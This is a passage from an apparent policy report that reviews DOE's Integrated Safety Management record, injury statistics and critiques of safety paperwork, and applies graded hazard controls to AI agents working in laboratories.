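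The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which had prompted DOE to create ISM, examined this in a January 2006 technical report, *Integrated Safety Management: The Foundation for an Effective Safety Culture*. Its reviewers spent two days at each of seven nuclear weapons sites, typically interviewing five managers and watching three operations per site. They found that work planning had become more formal everywhere, with regular briefings and written authorization. The report concluded that "the answer is not clear" as to whether the sites were safer.

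The Board found most of the problems in research and other non-routine work, where laboratories would like to use agents. It ranked the production plants well above the laboratories. The best example was the tritium operation at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where managers spent a lot of time on the floor and injury rates were consistently low. DOE's oversight office also reported lower injury rates at sites with mature ISM systems. Neither comparison shows that ISM was the reason, because the tritium work was relatively simple and the site had a strong safety culture from its earlier contractors.

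The Department of Energy replied that November in its *Integrated Safety Management System Manual* (2006) that the basic framework "remains valid", but acknowledged that sites differed substantially in commitment and effectiveness. GAO's auditors concluded the next year that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) could not tell whether its safety efforts worked, because it rarely measured outcomes. The NNSA answered that the record was "favorably impressive" given the number of employees and the hazards they faced, according to Government Executive's *GAO cites 'persistent safety problem' at nuclear weapons labs* (2007). Both statements could be true, since there was no comparison group.

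### What the injury figures show

DOE's recordable injury rate has roughly halved since 2005, but so has the rate for US private industry, so the fall may owe more to a general trend than to ISM. The rate counts injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid. DOE's was 1.6 per 100 full-time workers in 2005, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and Contractor Injury and Illness Experience by Operation Type* (2006). By 2025 it was 0.75. The private industry rate fell from 4.6 in 2005 to 2.3 in 2024, the latest figure in the National Safety Council's *Work-related Incident Rate Trends*. DOE's rate is much lower than the private industry rate, as it already was in 2005.

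The recent decline is even less informative. The table combines figures from two Department of Energy reports, *CAIRS Fiscal Years 2021-2025 In Review* (2025) and *ORPS Fiscal Years 2022-2025 In Review* (2026). The third column shows the rate without COVID-19 cases, recalculated from the hours worked.

| Fiscal year | Recordable cases per 100 workers | Without COVID-19 | All occurrence reports | High-level reports |
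|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.02 | 0.77 | – | – |
| 2022 | 1.23 | 0.78 | 947 | 81 |
| 2023 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1,104 | 97 |
| 2024 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1,059 | 94 |
| 2025 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 917 | 97 |

Nearly all the improvement since 2021 came from the end of the pandemic. Occurrence reports fell after 2023, but the number of high-level events hardly changed. Part of the rise in 2023 came from faults in one site's fire protection system. DOE warns against treating these counts as a measure of performance.

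The injury counts are also unreliable. The Department of Energy's *Lessons Learned from Assessments of Occupational Injury and Illness Recordkeeping and Reporting* (2025) describes a check of 188 cases at four sites by DOE's independent assessors. They found that 33 of the 46 cases contractors had classed as unrelated to work were work-related, and that 19 of the 107 classed as first aid were serious enough to be recordable. Contractors have a motive to undercount, because DOE often uses injury rates to evaluate them and sometimes to award contracts, according to the Department of Energy's *Understanding TRC and DART Rates* (2024). The assessors also found confusion about the rules, which could be another source of the errors.

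Even an accurate injury rate would be of little use for predicting another burst drum. In 2025, strains, blows from objects and falls made up 88% of DOE's cases, and fires and explosions caused none. Dekker and Pitzer describe a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing in which years with fewer reported incidents tended to have more deaths, with a correlation of −0.82. This correlation could have several causes, including under-reporting, but it is a good reason not to use minor injuries to predict major accidents.

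The 2006 review raised the same doubt. The rate of injuries that kept workers off the job had more than halved in 12 years, but it had been nearly 50% lower before 1990 than in the early 1990s, so a change in record-keeping may explain part of the fall. The number of investigations of serious accidents had not declined. Matthews (2005), the Board member who prepared the review, had already argued that these inconsistencies weakened the case for relaxing oversight.

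Nobody has shown that ISM as a whole prevents serious accidents. The evidence for particular controls is better because it doesn't depend on trends. The filters at WIPP plainly reduced the release, and if a laboratory doesn't stock wheat litter, nobody can put it in a drum, whatever the laboratory's safety culture. A laboratory can adopt such controls for its agents without first settling whether ISM works.

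### When paperwork takes the place of attention

Some safety researchers think systems like ISM can make things worse. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes what an organization does to manage safety, such as audits and forms, from actually preventing injury. It argues that organizations often treat this work as evidence that they are preventing injury, which is very hard to measure. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals often could not state an objective for their tasks.

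Weapons workers made similar complaints in 2006. One told the Board's reviewers that only the paperwork for a job had changed in five years. At the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble nuclear weapons, crews followed procedures exactly, but some operators could not identify the hazards or the safety controls. The Board worried that they might react badly to something unexpected. An agent that carries out a written procedure perfectly, but has no information about why each step is there, would pose the same risk.

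Paperwork also tends to accumulate. Organizations find it easy to add requirements after an accident and hard to remove them, according to AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026). This can happen quickly, as with the Idaho contractor's 71 corrective actions after the drums burst in 2018.

The critics also acknowledge benefits of safety bureaucracy and limits to their own case. Dekker (2014), in *The bureaucratization of safety*, accepts that bureaucracy has reduced harm and made safety more transparent. Rae and Provan argue that organizations may need safety work even when it prevents no injuries, because without it they could not convince outsiders that they are doing enough. For *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues spent about 200 hours on construction sites and held group discussions with 29 experts. They acknowledge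 that the link between clutter and serious injuries needs more evidence, and warn that careless removal could weaken real protections. An Australian water project that tried cutting its safety paperwork found that one type of safety card was a waste of time, but that permits to work "have their place", according to Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering*.

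The accidents don't fully support the critics either. Before the 2004 arc flash at SLAC, nobody had written a hazard analysis. The permit for cubicle 17 was too vague, and a shorter one would have been no better unless it named the live cubicles. The chemical compatibility evaluation in Idaho fits the criticism best, because the document existed but its key entry was "TBD".

Agents could make this problem much worse, because they can write a forty-page hazard analysis in a minute and a person still has to read it. The 2006 review found that weapons sites relied too much on automated hazard analysis tools, and one respondent thought the tools could let people "suspend rational thought". Language models are much more advanced than those tools, and their output is far more convincing.

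A laboratory can judge whether a document is worth keeping by asking if removing it would change which commands the software allows or what decisions people make. By this test, a permit that control software enforces is clearly worth keeping, but a long analysis that nobody uses to set a limit is not.

### Which controls suit an agent

Engineered limits and permits suit AI agents at least as well as they suit people, because software can check every command an agent issues. People are rarely supervised that closely, and most would strongly dislike it.

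Controls that depend on judgment are harder to transfer. A chemist may smell solvent or feel that a flask is too warm without being told to check, whereas an agent has only the sensors that someone installed. In most of the accidents described here, however, smell and touch would have added little. The warnings were orange smoke in a glovebox, a yellow crust, a label and a uranium measurement, and touching cubicle 17 to check whether it was live would have been dangerous. A camera or a database could have supplied most of that information, but the agent would have had to understand it.

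Accident investigations may understate the value of human senses, because they don't cover accidents that a technician prevented after smelling something odd. At WIPP, the shift manager opened the damper because he happened to hear a fan start. Before a laboratory removes people from a room, it should ask them what they notice there, and then decide which of those signs need a sensor.

Agents also have no body to injure or career to lose. Fear of injury deters people only from dangers they recognize, so it didn't protect the wireman at Los Alamos. But it probably prevents a lot of ordinary recklessness that never appears in an accident report, and an agent needs some other restraint in its place. The manager who approved the agent's use can still face discipline.

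AI agents have one large advantage over human crews because they have no bodies to injure. If a robot had turned over the swollen fuel plate in Idaho while the crew watched from another room, plutonium might still have escaped, but fewer people would have inhaled it. The benefit depends on people staying out of the room, including anyone who might go in to fix the robot.

### Comparing agents with real people

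It would be unfair to compare an agent with a chemist who never makes mistakes, or to compare the best agent trials with the worst human accidents. The published record roughly offers the second comparison. Accident boards select cases where people failed. The agent trials are few, mostly use dyes, water or test equipment, and come largely from companies and researchers with an interest in the result. Those groups published some failures, but they might not have published a trial that went badly wrong.

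The best way to compare error rates would be to have people and agents do the same task many times under the same conditions, which the trials rarely did. QuEra's script restored a laser faster than an expert could, and trained people recognized high-risk laboratory tasks much more reliably than the models of late 2025 did. These are very different skills, and neither result gives an error rate for routine manual work such as weighing and pipetting.

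Injury rates are easier to find. The recordable rate at DOE's science laboratories was 1.19 per 100 workers in the last quarter of fiscal year 2005 (Department of Energy, 2005). For all of DOE in 2025, the rate was 0.75, or one case in about 267,000 hours of work. To show with 95% confidence that agents injure people no more often than that, a laboratory would need about 800,000 hours of operation without an injury. That would take 91 years with one agent running day and night, or 11 months with a hundred.

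Most of those human injuries are strains and falls, which an agent's work is less likely to cause. Exposure to harmful substances is a better basis for comparison. DOE recorded 103 such cases in 314 million hours, or about one per 3 million hours. A single agent would have to run for more than 1,000 years without a case to show, with the same confidence, that it matches that rate. DOE's hours include office work, so the rate at a chemistry bench is probably higher and the required run somewhat shorter. The longest unattended stretch in the Toronto trial was a little over eight hours.

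Trials of this size are too small to show that agents are as safe as people, and none shows that agents are more dangerous. Large fleets of agents could provide enough data to compare them fairly quickly, but only if laboratories record operating hours as well as accidents. Until then, the argument for controls has to be based on how an agent could cause harm and how severe it could be.

### The cost, and the graded approach

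Procedures as strict as those for nuclear weapons work would stifle ordinary research. At Pantex, two years typically passed between the start of planning for a weapons campaign and the start of work. A chemist who wants to try six solvents can't wait that long, and there would be no point in using an AI agent that had to.

GAO also estimated that shutdowns at Los Alamos in 2004 and Lawrence Livermore in 2005, which accidents and rule violations helped cause, cost hundreds of millions of dollars in lost productivity. The 2006 review also cited a Los Alamos report that output at its plutonium facility rose after the facility made its operations more formal. Because the laboratory was reporting on its own work, this is only modest evidence that safety pays for itself.

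DOE hasn't weighed these costs well. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2012) called on DOE to determine the costs and benefits of an earlier reform that cut and merged safety requirements. According to Safety+Health's *Better analysis of DOE safety reforms needed, GAO says*, the benefits were unclear and the reforms had not fully addressed some safety concerns. The same questions apply to the directives DOE revised in August 2026.

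DOE's answer to the cost objection is the graded approach, which matches the controls to the hazard. The 2006 review gave an example with three levels, shown here beside a possible version for agents:

| Hazard | Controls for people | Controls for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The training and experience of workers and supervisors | Small amounts of harmless material, no dangerous device within reach, and a short permit |
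| Medium | Standard procedures, with hazards and controls identified for the particular job | A range of work that a specialist has analysed, software that checks every command, and a person on call |
| High | Formal technical safety requirements, practice on a mock-up and engineered safety features | All of these, with trials on harmless materials and a person who releases each hazardous step |

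The lowest level, which includes Carnegie Mellon's dye experiment, needs the biggest change. DOE can ask for little paperwork there because it trusts a trained worker to notice when a simple job stops being simple. A laboratory can't yet trust an agent to do this, so it should make the setup itself harmless. The agent then needs very little supervision.

Grading fails if someone puts a job at the wrong level. The 2006 review found that sites had misclassified jobs by misapplying their screening tools. It also described an accident that hurt two researchers while they were trying a new method of chemical synthesis, one of several research accidents that stricter controls would have prevented. Savannah River had a particularly effective system for research, partly because the researchers had developed it themselves. Chemists who will work beside an agent should likewise help to set its levels,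 since they know which reactions only seem simple.

An agent can also move from one level to another within an afternoon. If it starts a job with dye but can reach a bottle of concentrated peroxide, the laboratory should grade the job by the peroxide. The laboratory can then lower the grade by locking the bottle away, which takes less time than writing the analysis.
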